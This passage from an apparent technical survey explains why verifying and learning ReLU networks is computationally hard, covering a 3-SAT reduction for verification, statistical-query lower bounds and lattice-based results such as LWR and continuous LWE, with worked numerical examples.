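F reaches n/2 somewhere on the cube exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Suppose first that the input is an assignment that satisfies the formula. Every |x_i − ½| is ½, and these add up to n/2. Every clause has a true literal, so every L_j is at least 1, nothing is subtracted, and F = n/2.

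Now suppose that F = n/2 at some input. On the cube, each |x_i − ½| is at most ½, and the clause terms can only lower the total. So every |x_i − ½| must be exactly ½, and every clause term must be 0. The first condition means that every x_i is 0 or 1. The second means that every L_j is at least 1, so every clause has a true literal and the input is a satisfying assignment.

Take the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂). The second clause has L₂ = 1 − x₁ + x₂, so its term is max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the network is

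F(x₁, x₂) = |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

At (0, 1), F = ½ + ½ − 0 − 0 = 1, which is n/2, so setting x₁ to false and x₂ to true satisfies the formula. The input (1, 1) also gives 1. At (0, 0), the first clause fails and F = 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. At (1, 0), the second clause fails and F = 1 − 0 − 1 = 0.

Adding the clause (not x₂) makes the formula unsatisfiable. The new term is max(0, 1 − (1 − x₂)), which is just x₂ on the cube. It lowers F from 1 to 0 at (0, 1) and (1, 1) and changes nothing at the other two corners:

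| Input | Variable terms | x₁ or x₂ | not x₁ or x₂ | not x₂ | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

All four corners give 0, and by the argument above no other input can reach 1.

In fact, F does not exceed 0 for any input. For instance, moving from (0, 1) to (0, 0.8) cuts the penalty for the third clause from 1 to 0.8, but it also cuts |x₂ − ½| from 0.5 to 0.3, so the two changes cancel. The first clause now adds a penalty of 0.2, so F falls to −0.2.

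The same trade-off applies to every unsatisfiable formula in which no clause contains a variable twice. Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that fails some clause. If s is the total distance that rounding moved that clause's variables, then the clause's literals added up to s before rounding, so its penalty was at least 1 − s. The variable terms were at least s below their maximum total of n/2, so F was at most n/2 − s − (1 − s) = n/2 − 1.

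So the maximum of F is n/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at most n/2 − 1 if it is not. Verifying that F is at most n/2 − ½ on the whole cube is the same as proving that the formula has no solution. An efficient verifier for networks with one hidden layer and one output would solve 3-SAT efficiently.

The clause term is the same as in the *Reluplex* gadgets except for the leading 1, but F combines the conditions differently. Each term of F reaches its maximum only when its own condition holds, so F reaches the sum of these maxima only when all n + m conditions hold. The auditor can maximise the variable terms alone one input at a time, and the clause terms alone by linear programming. Maximising them together is difficult because the variable terms push the inputs into the corners, where the clause terms may conflict.

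*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) describes hardness for one hidden layer and one output as open until its own proof, but Sälzer and Lange had already proved it for the unit cube. Sälzer and Lange state their theorem for the target "output exactly n/2", which is equivalent to "output at least n/2" because F never exceeds n/2. The 2024 proof is more general, since it covers every input set that contains a solid region.

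### Simple weights

Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks in which every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, where c and d are any positive fractions. Their construction for this case uses several hidden layers and more than one output. If the input set may relate inputs to one another, for instance by requiring that x₁ = −x₂, the two values −c and c are enough to make the problem NP-hard.

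They also prove that the problem is still NP-hard when each ReLU neuron reads only one input. This is only because the network has many outputs that must meet their conditions together. With one hidden layer and one output, such a network is a sum of functions of one variable each, so an auditor can find its maximum over a box by maximizing over each input separately.

From results like these, Sälzer and Lange concluded that useful classes of networks with an efficient verification algorithm are unlikely to exist, but they did not prove this. Nearly every trained network has a negative weight, a zero and a positive weight. This places it in a class that contains some hard networks, but doesn't show that the network itself is hard to verify.

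### Settling for an approximate answer

Estimating the maximum to within an error of less than ½ is also NP-hard, because the estimate would still distinguish the two values separated by the gap in F, n/2 and n/2 − 1. Allowing a larger fixed error doesn't make the auditor's problem easier, because multiplying all the output weights by 1,000 widens the gap to 1,000.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had already proved a result of this kind for robustness, in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. They considered the smallest change to a given input that turns the network's output from negative to positive, measuring the size of a change by summing the absolute changes to the input's coordinates. An auditor would like a guaranteed lower bound on this size, since any change smaller than the bound leaves the decision the same. A bound of 0 is always correct but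 useless, so the bound should be within some known factor of the true value.

They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

The proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. Suppose the elements are 1, 2 and 3 and the sets are A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3}. The smallest cover has two sets, for example A and B. The network has one input for each set, and all inputs start at 0. Its layers work as follows:

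1. For each set, the network computes a score that is positive only if the set's input is above 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of sets. Here that threshold is 2/3.
2. For each element, it takes the highest score among the sets that contain the element.
3. The output is the lowest of these element scores.

The output is positive only if every element belongs to some set whose input is above 2/3. Element 1 requires A, and element 3 requires B or C, so two inputs must each rise by more than 2/3. The critical distance is 4/3, which is 2/3 times the size of the smallest cover. In general the distance is 1 − 1/d times that size, so any good approximation of the distance gives an equally good approximation of the size of the smallest cover. Earlier researchers had proved that approximating that size to within a factor of about ln n is NP-hard.

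In that earlier result, n is the number of elements. The network also needs neurons for the sets and for computing the highest and lowest scores, so if n were the total number of neurons, the constant in front of the logarithm would be smaller. The guarantee would still have to worsen as networks grow.

Weng and colleagues' theorem applies to deep networks and does not directly cover those with one hidden layer. The network in their proof finds the largest and smallest of long lists of numbers, which ReLU neurons do by comparing a few at a time over several layers. The theorem also concerns only guarantees that hold for every network, and the same paper describes fast algorithms whose certified radius, on small networks, was within a factor of two or three of the exact one. Weng and colleagues also derived an explicit lower bound on running time, but it depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis,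 while the main theorem needs only P ≠ NP.

### Showing a violation and showing there is none

Suppose a developer states that the output of the two-clause network above never exceeds ½ on the unit cube. A critic can refute this with two numbers, 0 and 1. Anyone can put them into the network, get an output of 1, and see that the statement is false, without trusting the critic or knowing how the critic found the numbers. Sälzer and Lange's repair of the NP argument shows that every false statement of this kind has a refutation that is short and quick to check.

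For the three-clause network the statement is true, but a single input can't prove it. One proof combines the rounding argument with a table of all four corners. With n variables, such a table has 2ⁿ rows. Sometimes there is a shorter proof, as there is here: the clause (not x₂) forces x₂ to be false, and the other two clauses then require x₁ to be both true and false. But nobody knows a method that gives a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula, and most complexity theorists believe none exists. The bound question is coNP-complete, so if every true bound had a short, checkable proof, NP and coNP would be the same class.

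Reluplex's results have the same imbalance. A counterexample is one list of numbers, but a proof that none exists is a tree of cases, each ending in a contradiction, and in the worst case the number of cases doubles with every neuron. A developer who wants to convince an auditor that a network is safe may have to hand over a proof too long to check, or ask the auditor to repeat the whole computation. If the search runs out of time before finding a counterexample, one may still exist.

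The imbalance is in checking an answer, and finding one can be hard in both directions. Someone who builds F from a formula with a known solution has the violating input from the start, while an auditor who sees only the weights has to search for it. NP-hardness does not guarantee that this search is hard, because it is a worst-case notion and provides no method for generating hard formulas together with their solutions. Cryptography needs such a method, so it relies on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP.

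## 2020 to 2026: Gaussian inputs, restricted algorithms and labels without noise

Researchers studied standard Gaussian inputs to prove that learning succeeds there or to find out what prevents it. They developed several efficient algorithms for learning networks with one hidden layer, but Li and colleagues note that all of them needed some assumption about the weights, for instance that no neuron's weight vector is a linear combination of the others'.

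Much of this work also assumes exact labels, y = f(x), which are roughly what someone gets by recording a working model's outputs. Exact labels make hardness more difficult to prove. Learning with errors, for example, relies on noise, because without it Gaussian elimination would easily recover the secret.

### Learning from averages

One way to make progress was to prove hardness only for a restricted type of algorithm. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm chooses a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, and a tolerance τ, then receives some number within τ of the average of φ over the distribution. It has no access to individual examples. Averaging φ over about 1/τ² examples is enough to answer such a query. In a correlational query, φ(x, y) has the form g(x)·y, so the answer measures only the correlation between the labels and g(x).

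Gradient descent on squared loss needs only correlational queries. It repeatedly adjusts each parameter of a predictor h in the direction that lowers the average of (h(x) − y)². The slope of this average with respect to a parameter is the average of 2h(x)h′(x) minus the average of 2y·h′(x), where h′ is the slope of h with respect to the same parameter. The first average contains no labels, so a learner who knows the input distribution can compute it without data. The second is a correlational query. For the predictor h(x) = θx with a single standard Gaussian input, the slope is 2θ minus twice the average of xy, so the learner needs data only to estimate the average of xy. A lower bound for correlational queries therefore applies to gradient descent on squared loss for networks of any size.

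### Two families of uncorrelated networks

In June 2020 two groups independently proved such lower bounds for one hidden layer, with Gaussian inputs and exact labels. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, chose r of the d inputs and built a network with one neuron for each way of putting plus and minus signs in front of them. Each neuron receives the signed sum divided by √r. Its output weight is 1 if the number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. With ReLU neurons r should be even, because for larger odd r everything cancels. For r = 2, the network is

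f(x) = [max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, −x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)] / √2,

which simplifies to (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2. The output is about 1.41 at (3, 1), −1.41 at (−3, 1) and 1.41 again at (−3, −1). Changing the sign of either input changes the sign of the output.

A second network can be built in the same way from x₂ and x₃. Changing the sign of x₁ changes the sign of the first network's output but leaves the second's the same, so their product changes sign. Under a Gaussian distribution, x₁ and −x₁ are equally likely, so positive and negative products cancel and the average product is exactly 0. The same argument works for any two networks built from different sets of r inputs, because some input belongs to one set and not to the other.

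With 100 inputs and r = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ such networks, each with 1,024 neurons. If all of them and the query function g are scaled so that their average square is 1, the squares of g's correlations with the networks add up to at most 1, because the networks are uncorrelated and the correlations behave like coordinates of a unit vector. So at most 1/τ² of the networks can have a correlation with g above τ, and 0 is an acceptable answer for all the others. With τ = 0.001, a query that returns 0 eliminates at most a million networks, and a learner may need about 17 million queries to eliminate them all.

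A learner that uses correlational queries needs at least d^(c·log k) of them to learn networks of width k, where c is some positive constant, even if the tolerance is as small as d^(−c·log k). This number exceeds every polynomial in d once k grows like a power of d. Goel and colleagues also proved that the networks' outputs are large enough that always predicting 0 fails.

They tried gradient descent on a small case with 14 inputs, where the target had 256 ReLU neurons and the trained network had 1,280. After training on 6,000 examples, the error on those examples was close to zero, but the error on new inputs was high. With 14 inputs and r = 8 there are only 3,003 possible targets, so a learner who knew the construction could have tested each one.

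Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, obtained a bound that grows much faster with the width. Their network depends on two coordinates, u and v, and has 2r neurons. The neurons' weight vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, and their output weights alternate between 1 and −1. For r = 2, the network computes |u| − |v|, the function above rotated by 45 degrees.

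Turning the plane by 180/r degrees swaps the positive and negative neurons, which reverses the sign of the output. The output therefore oscillates at least r times along any circle around the origin. A polynomial of degree below r varies too slowly to match these oscillations, so its correlation with the network is exactly 0.

Diakonikolas and colleagues then hide the two coordinates in a random plane of the d-dimensional input space. Two random planes in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. If the cosine between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other is at most u₀, the correlation between the networks hidden in them is at most about u₀^r. With 10,000 inputs, u₀ is typically around 0.02, so for r = 10 the correlation is about 10⁻¹⁷. An informative query has to be accurate to roughly the square root of that correlation, which takes about 10¹⁷ examples.

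They proved that a correlational learner needs either queries with a tolerance of d^(−c·k) or a number of queries exponential in some power of d. Answering queries that accurately takes about d^(2c·k) examples, so the learner is inefficient whenever the width k grows with d, however slowly. Both families depend on negative output weights, and the same paper gives an efficient learner for narrow networks whose output weights are all positive.

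### Algorithms that these bounds do not cover

The 2020 bounds are unconditional, so they do not assume that lattice problems are hard, or even that P ≠ NP. But they limit only algorithms that use correlational queries. A general statistical query may also square the label, or test whether it falls in some range. Chen and colleagues point out that general queries can be much more powerful. For example, the Hermite polynomials of a given degree are uncorrelated under Gaussian inputs, so the counting argument applies to them too, but algorithms that use general queries learn them with far fewer queries than the correlational bound requires.

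Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes found a broader obstacle to SQ lower bounds. If any two functions in a finite class almost never agree on a random input, a single exact example in principle identifies the function. A query can then return one binary digit of that function's number in a list of the class. The average is 0 or 1, so a few queries recover the whole number. Such a query may take extremely long to compute, but SQ lower bounds count only the number of queries. After this result, many researchers believed that a general SQ lower bound for real-valued functions needed noisy labels. Goel and colleagues proved a general SQ lower bound for a noisy classification problem, in which the network's output only sets the probability of each label.

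Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, is not an SQ algorithm, because it processes individual examples. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed that it can imitate any polynomial-time learner if someone designs the network for that purpose. An unconditional proof that stochastic gradient descent fails would therefore prove P ≠ NP. To rule out every efficient learner, researchers have to return to cryptographic assumptions, and so to problems about bits and whole numbers.

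### Lifting a problem from bits to Gaussian inputs

Daniely and Vardi found a way to turn a function that is hard to learn on random bit strings into one that is hard to learn on Gaussian inputs. For each bit, they draw a number from a standard Gaussian and make it positive if the bit is 1 and negative if the bit is 0. The string 101 might become (0.8, −1.3, 0.4), and the signs are enough to recover it. If the bits are uniformly random, the resulting input is exactly Gaussian.

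Labeling the inputs is difficult because a ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump from 0 to 1 as an input crosses zero. Enormous weights could make the transition so steep that inputs almost never land in it, but then the hardness would come from those weights. With weights of polynomial size, a noticeable share of inputs land in the transition, where f would be applied to values other than 0 and 1. The person doing the conversion knows f only on bit strings, so she could not label those inputs correctly.

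Daniely and Vardi's solution is to make the network output 0 there. They use two small functions of one variable, both easy to build from ReLU neurons. The function ramp(t) rises from 0 at −δ to 1 at δ and is constant outside that interval. The function bump(t) equals 1 when t is within δ of zero, equals 0 beyond 2δ, and is linear in between. If f takes values between 0 and 1, the lifted network is

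F(z) = max(0, f(ramp(z₁), …, ramp(z_d)) − bump(z₁) − … − bump(z_d)).

If some input lies on its ramp, its bump subtracts 1 and the output is 0, whatever f returns. Otherwise, the ramps reproduce the bits exactly. In both cases, F(z) equals max(0, y − the sum of the bumps), so it depends only on z and the original label y.

If δ = 0.1 and 101 has label 1, the input (0.8, −1.3, 0.4) gets label 1. Changing the last coordinate to 0.15 makes its bump 0.5 and lowers the label to 0.5. Changing it to 0.05 lowers the label to 0.

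A learner for the lifted networks can serve as a learner for bit strings. One converts the examples, runs the learner, and converts each new string the same way before predicting its label. This works because few inputs land near the ramps. With 100 coordinates and δ = 0.0001, only about 1.6% of Gaussian inputs have any coordinate within 2δ of zero, and the ramp's slope is a manageable 5,000.

The lift adds two hidden layers, one for the ramps and one for the outer ReLU. Daniely and Vardi applied it to functions based on local pseudorandom generators. In these functions, the secret is a random string, each example encodes a choice of a few positions in it, and the label is a fixed rule applied to the bits in those positions. One candidate rule combines the parity of some of the bits with the majority vote of the others. A network with one hidden layer can compute such labels, so the lifted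 networks have three hidden layers. Assuming local pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient algorithm of any kind can learn these networks from exact labels, even to a small constant error.

### Rounding in place of noise

Chen and colleagues reduced the number of hidden layers from three to two. Their lift works for functions that depend on the input only through a whole number h(x) with polynomially many possible values. For a function that one hidden layer can compute, h is a weighted sum. A single layer of neurons then both tests the value of h and switches the output off near the ramps.

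For two inputs the gadget is small enough to write down. Let

ψ(s₁, s₂, t) = max(0, t − s₁ + s₂) + max(0, t + s₁ − s₂) − max(0, 2t),

where s₁ and s₂ lie between 0 and 1. This is 0 for every whole number t except t = 0, where it equals |s₁ − s₂|. Now combine four copies:

G(s₁, s₂, t) = ½[ψ(1, s₂, t) + ψ(s₁, 1, t) − ψ(s₁, s₂, t) − ψ(1, 1, t)].

If s₁ or s₂ is 1, the copies cancel in pairs and G is 0 for every t. At t = 0, G equals 1 minus the larger of s₁ and s₂, and G is 0 at all other whole numbers t.

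Suppose f is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The lifted network is G(bump(z₁), bump(z₂), ramp(z₁) + ramp(z₂) − 1). It returns 1 at (0.8, −1.3), where the ramps add up to 1. It returns 0 at (0.8, 0.9), where they add up to 2, and at (0.8, 0.05), where the second bump is 1. The ramps and bumps form the first hidden layer, and G forms the second.

With d inputs, the same pattern of cancellation would need 2^d copies. Chen and colleagues made the ramps so narrow that more than m inputs almost never land on them at once, where m grows very slowly with d. They then needed cancellation only when between 1 and m inputs land on ramps, which takes about d^(2m) neurons. This is slightly more than polynomial in d, so they added irrelevant inputs until the network's size was polynomial in the total number of inputs. Because of this padding, they had to assume that the underlying problem resists algorithms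 that take slightly more than polynomial time. Their theorem also rules out only learners that reach an error of one over some polynomial, whereas the original lift rules out even a constant squared error of 1/64.

The functions from local generators do not have the required form, so Chen and colleagues used learning with rounding (LWR), a variant of learning with errors in which rounding replaces the random noise. In the earlier example modulo 11, the secret (4, 7) gave 2s₁ + 3s₂ = 7 and 5s₁ + s₂ = 5. Rounding to three levels means multiplying each result by 3/11 and taking the nearest whole number, so 7 becomes 2 and 5 becomes 1. Because 6, 8 and 9 also become 2, the rounded results do not provide the exact equations that elimination needs. The same input still always gets the same label, as exact labels require.

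The label depends only on the weighted sum of the inputs before reduction, which is a whole number with polynomially many possible values. One hidden layer can therefore compute the label, and the lift gives hardness for two hidden layers with Gaussian inputs. In the formal theorem, "depth-2" means two hidden layers. The term usually means one hidden layer, so the theorem could be misread as settling that case.

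Chen and colleagues show, as a corollary, that if LWR is hard, no efficient algorithm learns every one-hidden-layer ReLU network to small error from uniformly random bit strings with exact labels. When the numbers in each LWR example are written in binary, the inputs are uniformly random bits and no lift is necessary. Daniely and Vardi had needed two hidden layers for uniform bits.

The same lift also produced the general SQ lower bound that many had thought impossible. Any two of the lifted networks agree on a substantial share of inputs, so a single example is not enough to identify the network. This avoids the obstacle that Vempala and Wilmes found. The bound is unconditional and applies to networks with two hidden layers.

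One of the two proofs lifts parity functions. The resulting networks are hard for every SQ algorithm, but an algorithm that looks at single examples can learn them easily. It discards the inputs near the ramps, reads the bits from the signs of the others, and finds the parity by Gaussian elimination. An SQ bound therefore doesn't show that a problem is hard for all algorithms. The other proof uses the LWR functions, for which nobody knows a similarly efficient algorithm.

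The hardness of LWR is less well supported than that of learning with errors. The known reductions from learning with errors work at polynomial modulus only if the modulus is larger than the number of examples, by a factor that depends on the noise and the rounding. A learner may take any polynomial number of examples, so for any fixed polynomial modulus, the reductions don't rule out efficient learners that use more examples than the modulus allows. Cryptographers conjecture that LWR is still hard in this case, and several proposed encryption schemes rely on its hardness.

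### Exact labels from worst-case lattices

*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) removed the limit on the number of examples by changing the rounding rule. A small version of the rule uses modulus 3 and three measurements v₁, v₂ and v₃, each an exact weighted sum of the secret numbers modulo 3. The rule computes v₁ + v₃, v₂ + v₃ − v₁ and v₃ − v₂ as ordinary whole numbers, divides each by 3, rounds down, and adds the results modulo 3 to get the label. The measurements (2, 1, 2) give 4, 1 and 1, which become 1, 0 and 0 after dividing and rounding down, so the label is 1. Each label comes from exactly nine of the 27 possible triples.

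The security proof starts with learning with errors, where the noise is Gaussian. It applies a random transformation, chosen independently of the data, to both sides of the noisy equations. This spreads the errors almost evenly over the label-0 triples (much longer lists in the full version). Every list is the sum of one label-0 list and a multiple of a fixed direction, and the multiple equals the list's label, so rounding absorbs the error completely. The proof can make the spreading as even as a given number of examples requires without changing the modulus or the functions. The proof checker Lean has accepted an AI-written proof of the theorem about this transformation.

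An efficient algorithm that distinguishes these labels from random ones, using any polynomial number of examples, would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP on every lattice with some polynomial gap. A network with two hidden layers can compute the labels. The first layer rounds down, and the second reduces the sum modulo q and scales it to lie between 0 and 1. If the lattice problem is hard, even an efficient quantum learner cannot reliably reach a squared error of 1/100 on all these networks, while always predicting ½ gives an error of about 1/12.

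The parameters are polynomial but very large. With 98 secret numbers, the modulus is more than 10¹³² and each example contains over 10³²⁴ measurements. The proof relies on GapSVP being hard for a gap of roughly n^64, where n is the lattice dimension, compared with n^1.5 in Regev's cipher. Qian attributes the large exponents to coarse estimates and expects that a finer analysis could reduce the modulus and the number of measurements.

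The inputs are uniform on a finite grid of whole numbers, not Gaussian. Daniely and Vardi's lift should extend the result to Gaussian inputs, but the networks would then have four hidden layers. Qian also does not prove that ordinary LWR is hard, so the theorems of Chen and colleagues still depend on the conjecture that it is.

### The unsettled case with one hidden layer

Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn every one-hidden-layer ReLU network of polynomial width from standard Gaussian inputs with exact labels. The 2020 bounds rule out efficient learning by gradient descent on squared loss and other correlational methods, but no general SQ bound or cryptographic proof covers this case. The lifts do not apply because they use one hidden layer to recover the bits and at least one more to compute with them.

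Li and colleagues proved hardness for the same networks when the labels carry Gaussian noise with variance as small as one over any polynomial. Under stronger lattice assumptions, their argument extends to much smaller noise, leaving open only the cases where the labels are exact or have exponentially small noise. An efficient learner may well exist for those cases, because the LLL lattice algorithm can exploit labels this precise and does learn a single neuron that computes a cosine instead of a ReLU.

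Such a learner might be of little use to an auditor. With 300 inputs, an "exponentially small" error could be around e⁻³⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹³⁰, but computers usually store outputs to about 7 or 16 significant digits. A method that depends on 130 correct digits would not work on these stored outputs. The theorem of Li and colleagues does not strictly apply to them, because rounding to 16 digits is not Gaussian noise.

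## 2021 to 2024: lattice problems make one hidden layer hard to learn

To prove hardness for a single hidden layer without lifting a problem from bits, researchers needed a hard problem whose inputs were already Gaussian. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) provided one, and Li and colleagues used it in 2024 to prove their theorem about one-hidden-layer ReLU networks.

### Noisy equations with Gaussian inputs

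In continuous learning with errors, or CLWE, the secret is a direction in d-dimensional space, given by a list w of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. Each example consists of a standard Gaussian input x and the label

z = γ(w·x) + noise, modulo 1.

"Modulo 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The frequency γ is public, and the noise is Gaussian with a small variance β. The task is to distinguish these examples from pairs in which z is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, independent of x.

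For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and γ = 5, the input (1.2, −0.5) gives w·x = 0.72 − 0.4 = 0.32 and γ(w·x) = 1.6. The label is the fractional part, 0.6, plus a little noise. The labels divide space into parallel layers perpendicular to w, each 1/γ thick, and before noise the label rises from 0 to 1 across each layer. Anyone who knows w can see this pattern by sorting the examples by w·x. Without w, the labels alone reveal almost nothing, because their distribution is nearly uniform. At γ = 20, it differs from uniform by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

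The problem is easy if the frequency γ is small. Inputs with labels near 0 lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, so their variance along w differs very slightly from their variance in other directions. Bruna and colleagues gave an algorithm that detects this difference in about e^(γ²) steps, which is efficient if γ is at most √(log d). *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) describes another method, which fits a polynomial whose degree is proportional to γ². So the problem can be hard only if γ grows with d, and a higher frequency requires more neurons.

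### From lattices to CLWE

Bruna and colleagues proved that CLWE is hard if the short-vector problem GapSVP is. They require γ to be at least 2√d and the ratio of γ to the noise to be at most polynomial. (They scale the Gaussian differently, and in the units used here about 0.8√d is enough.)

The reduction starts by drawing random points of the given lattice from a bell curve wide enough to make them easy to generate. It then narrows the curve in rounds of two steps each, until the points are close enough to the origin that they can be used to solve GapSVP.

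The classical step uses the dual lattice, which consists of the vectors whose inner product with every point of the original lattice is an integer. Suppose t is a target near some unknown dual point u, and the task is to find the offset v = t − u. For any lattice point y, y·u is an integer, so y·t and y·v have the same fractional part. For example, the lattice of integer pairs is its own dual. If u = (3, −2) and v = (0.1, 0.2), then t = (3.1, −1.8), and for y = (4, 1), y·t is 10.6 and y·v is 0.6. Someone who knows t and y but not v can therefore label y with the fractional part of y·v. Adding a little noise to smooth out the grid turns these labelled points into CLWE examples whose secret direction is the direction of v.

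A CLWE solver outputs only "pattern" or "no pattern", but the reduction can use these outputs to guide a random walk. At each step, it changes its current guess and keeps the change only if the solver's outputs indicate that the guess has moved closer to v.

The other step, which Regev introduced in 2005, uses a quantum computer to turn a method for finding such offsets into samples from a narrower bell curve on the original lattice. Each round multiplies the width by √d/γ, so the condition γ ≥ 2√d ensures that the width at least halves. Because this step needs a quantum computer, an efficient CLWE solver yields a quantum algorithm for GapSVP, even if the solver runs on an ordinary computer.

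*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) gives a classical reduction from ordinary LWE to continuous LWE. The reduction first converts LWE to a version in which every entry of the secret is 1 or −1. It then adds noise to the coefficients and labels to fill the gaps between whole numbers. This disturbs the labels only slightly, because the secret's entries are small.

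The next step makes the coefficients Gaussian. For example, suppose the modulus is 11, the secret is (1, −1) and the coefficients are (2, 5). The label is then 2 − 5 = −3, which equals 8 modulo 11. Dividing by 11 turns the coefficients into 2/11 and 5/11 and the label into 8/11. Adding or subtracting 1 from either coefficient changes their difference by a whole number, so the fractional part of the difference is still 8/11. The reduction can therefore replace each coefficient with a random number that has the same fractional part, chosen so that the new coefficients follow a bell curve almost exactly. Finally, it rescales the inputs and rotates them at random, which makes every secret direction equally likely.

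An earlier classical result reduces GapSVP in √d dimensions to LWE in d dimensions. Gupte and colleagues combined it with a reduction from LWE to CLWE to obtain a fully classical reduction from GapSVP to CLWE. The drawback is a smaller lattice, since 10,000 inputs correspond to only 100 lattice dimensions. With this reduction, the argument below also works under the weaker assumption that no efficient classical algorithm solves GapSVP, though for slightly wider networks.

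### From CLWE to a periodic neuron

CLWE labels jump from 1 back to 0 at the edge of each layer, and a ReLU network cannot jump. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, removed the jumps by applying a periodic function φ to each label. If φ repeats itself every time its argument grows by 1, dropping whole numbers makes no difference, and

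φ(z) = φ(γ(w·x) + noise).

If φ also never changes faster than its argument, noise of size 0.02 moves the result by at most 0.02. The new label is therefore φ(γ(w·x)) plus a small error. The function φ(γ(w·x)) is a periodic neuron, a single unit that applies φ to a weighted sum. A learner that can predict such neurons despite small errors would reveal whether the labels contain a pattern and so solve CLWE.

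Song and colleagues used the cosine as their main example and showed that computing time is the only obstacle to learning when the errors are below a small constant. Their algorithm tries every direction in a fine grid and counts how many examples each one fits. It needs only about d·log(γ/β) examples, where β is the bound on the errors, but its running time is exponential in d.

Song and colleagues' hardness result rules out only learners that tolerate adversarial noise, meaning any errors up to a given size. They assumed this tolerance because the error in the label depends on the input, and only its size has a simple bound. For example, suppose φ has a peak at ¼ with slopes of 1 and −1 on either side. At the peak, adding noise of 0.02 or −0.02 before applying φ lowers the label by 0.02. Halfway up the rising side, noise of 0.02 raises the label and noise of −0.02 lowers it. A learner designed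 for Gaussian noise might not tolerate such errors, so the result left open whether a learner of that kind exists.

### Covering the errors with Gaussian noise

Li and colleagues closed this gap by adding more noise. After applying φ, they add an independent Gaussian number ξ with standard deviation σ, much larger than √β, the standard deviation of the original CLWE noise ξ₀. They then compare the label they have with the label they want:

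φ(γ(w·x) + ξ₀) + ξ and φ(γ(w·x)) + ξ.

For a fixed input and a fixed ξ₀, both labels follow bell curves of standard deviation σ, with centers at most |ξ₀| apart. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. For these two curves it is at most |ξ₀|/(2σ). The average of |ξ₀| is √(2β/π), so the distance between the two distributions of examples is at most

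√(2β/π)/(2σ) = √β/(√(2π)σ).

If σ is 0.1 and √β is 10⁻⁷, this comes to about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per example. Over 10,000 examples the distance grows to at most 0.004, so a learner's probability of success changes by at most 0.4 percentage points. The added noise makes the awkward errors practically impossible to notice without removing them.

A polynomial-time learner uses some polynomial number m of examples. Once m is fixed, β can be chosen small enough that √β is at most σ/(100m), because CLWE is hard for noise as small as one over any polynomial.

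### A triangle wave made of ReLU neurons

Song and colleagues had pointed out that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network can approximate the cosine. In the new argument, however, the Gaussian noise might not cover the approximation error. Li and colleagues instead chose a φ that a ReLU network can compute exactly over a long interval.

Their φ is a triangle wave. It rises from 0 at t = 0 to ¼ at t = ¼, falls to −¼ at t = ¾, and returns to 0 at t = 1, where the pattern starts again. For any positive whole number R, the network is

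N(t) = max(0, t + R) − max(0, t − R) + 2·S(t),

where S(t) is the sum, over k = 1, 2, …, 2R, of

max(0, t + R + ¼ − k) − max(0, t + R + ¾ − k).

N(t) equals φ(t) for t from −R to R and is 0 elsewhere. It has two neurons outside the sum and two for each of the 2R values of k, for a total of 4R + 2.

For R = 1 there are six neurons. The table lists the point at which each one switches on and its contribution at t = 0.2.

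| Switches on at | Output weight | Neuron's value at 0.2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| −0.75 | −2 | 0.95 | −1.9 |
| −0.25 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.2, which is φ(0.2). The neuron at −1 starts the wave with slope 1. Each weight of −2 then turns a rise into a fall, each weight of 2 turns a fall into a rise, and the last neuron makes the function flat. At t = 0.4, where the wave is falling from its peak, the fourth neuron is also active, with value 0.15, and the output is 1.4 − 2.3 + 1.3 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is φ(0.4).

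Replacing t by γ(w·x) gives a network with d inputs. Every neuron then has the same weight vector, γw, and the neurons differ only in their biases and output weights. Many known efficient learners require the neurons' weight vectors to be linearly independent, which fails here because the vectors are all equal. Anyone who has the weights can check these networks easily, because the output depends only on the single number w·x.

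With d = 100 inputs, the frequency γ = 2√d is 20, and choosing R = 100 gives 402 neurons. Since w·x is a standard Gaussian, γ(w·x) has standard deviation 20. It leaves the interval from −100 to 100 only when w·x is more than five standard deviations from zero, which happens with probability about 6 in 10 million. Outside the interval, the network returns 0 while the true wave continues, so the two differ by at most ¼.

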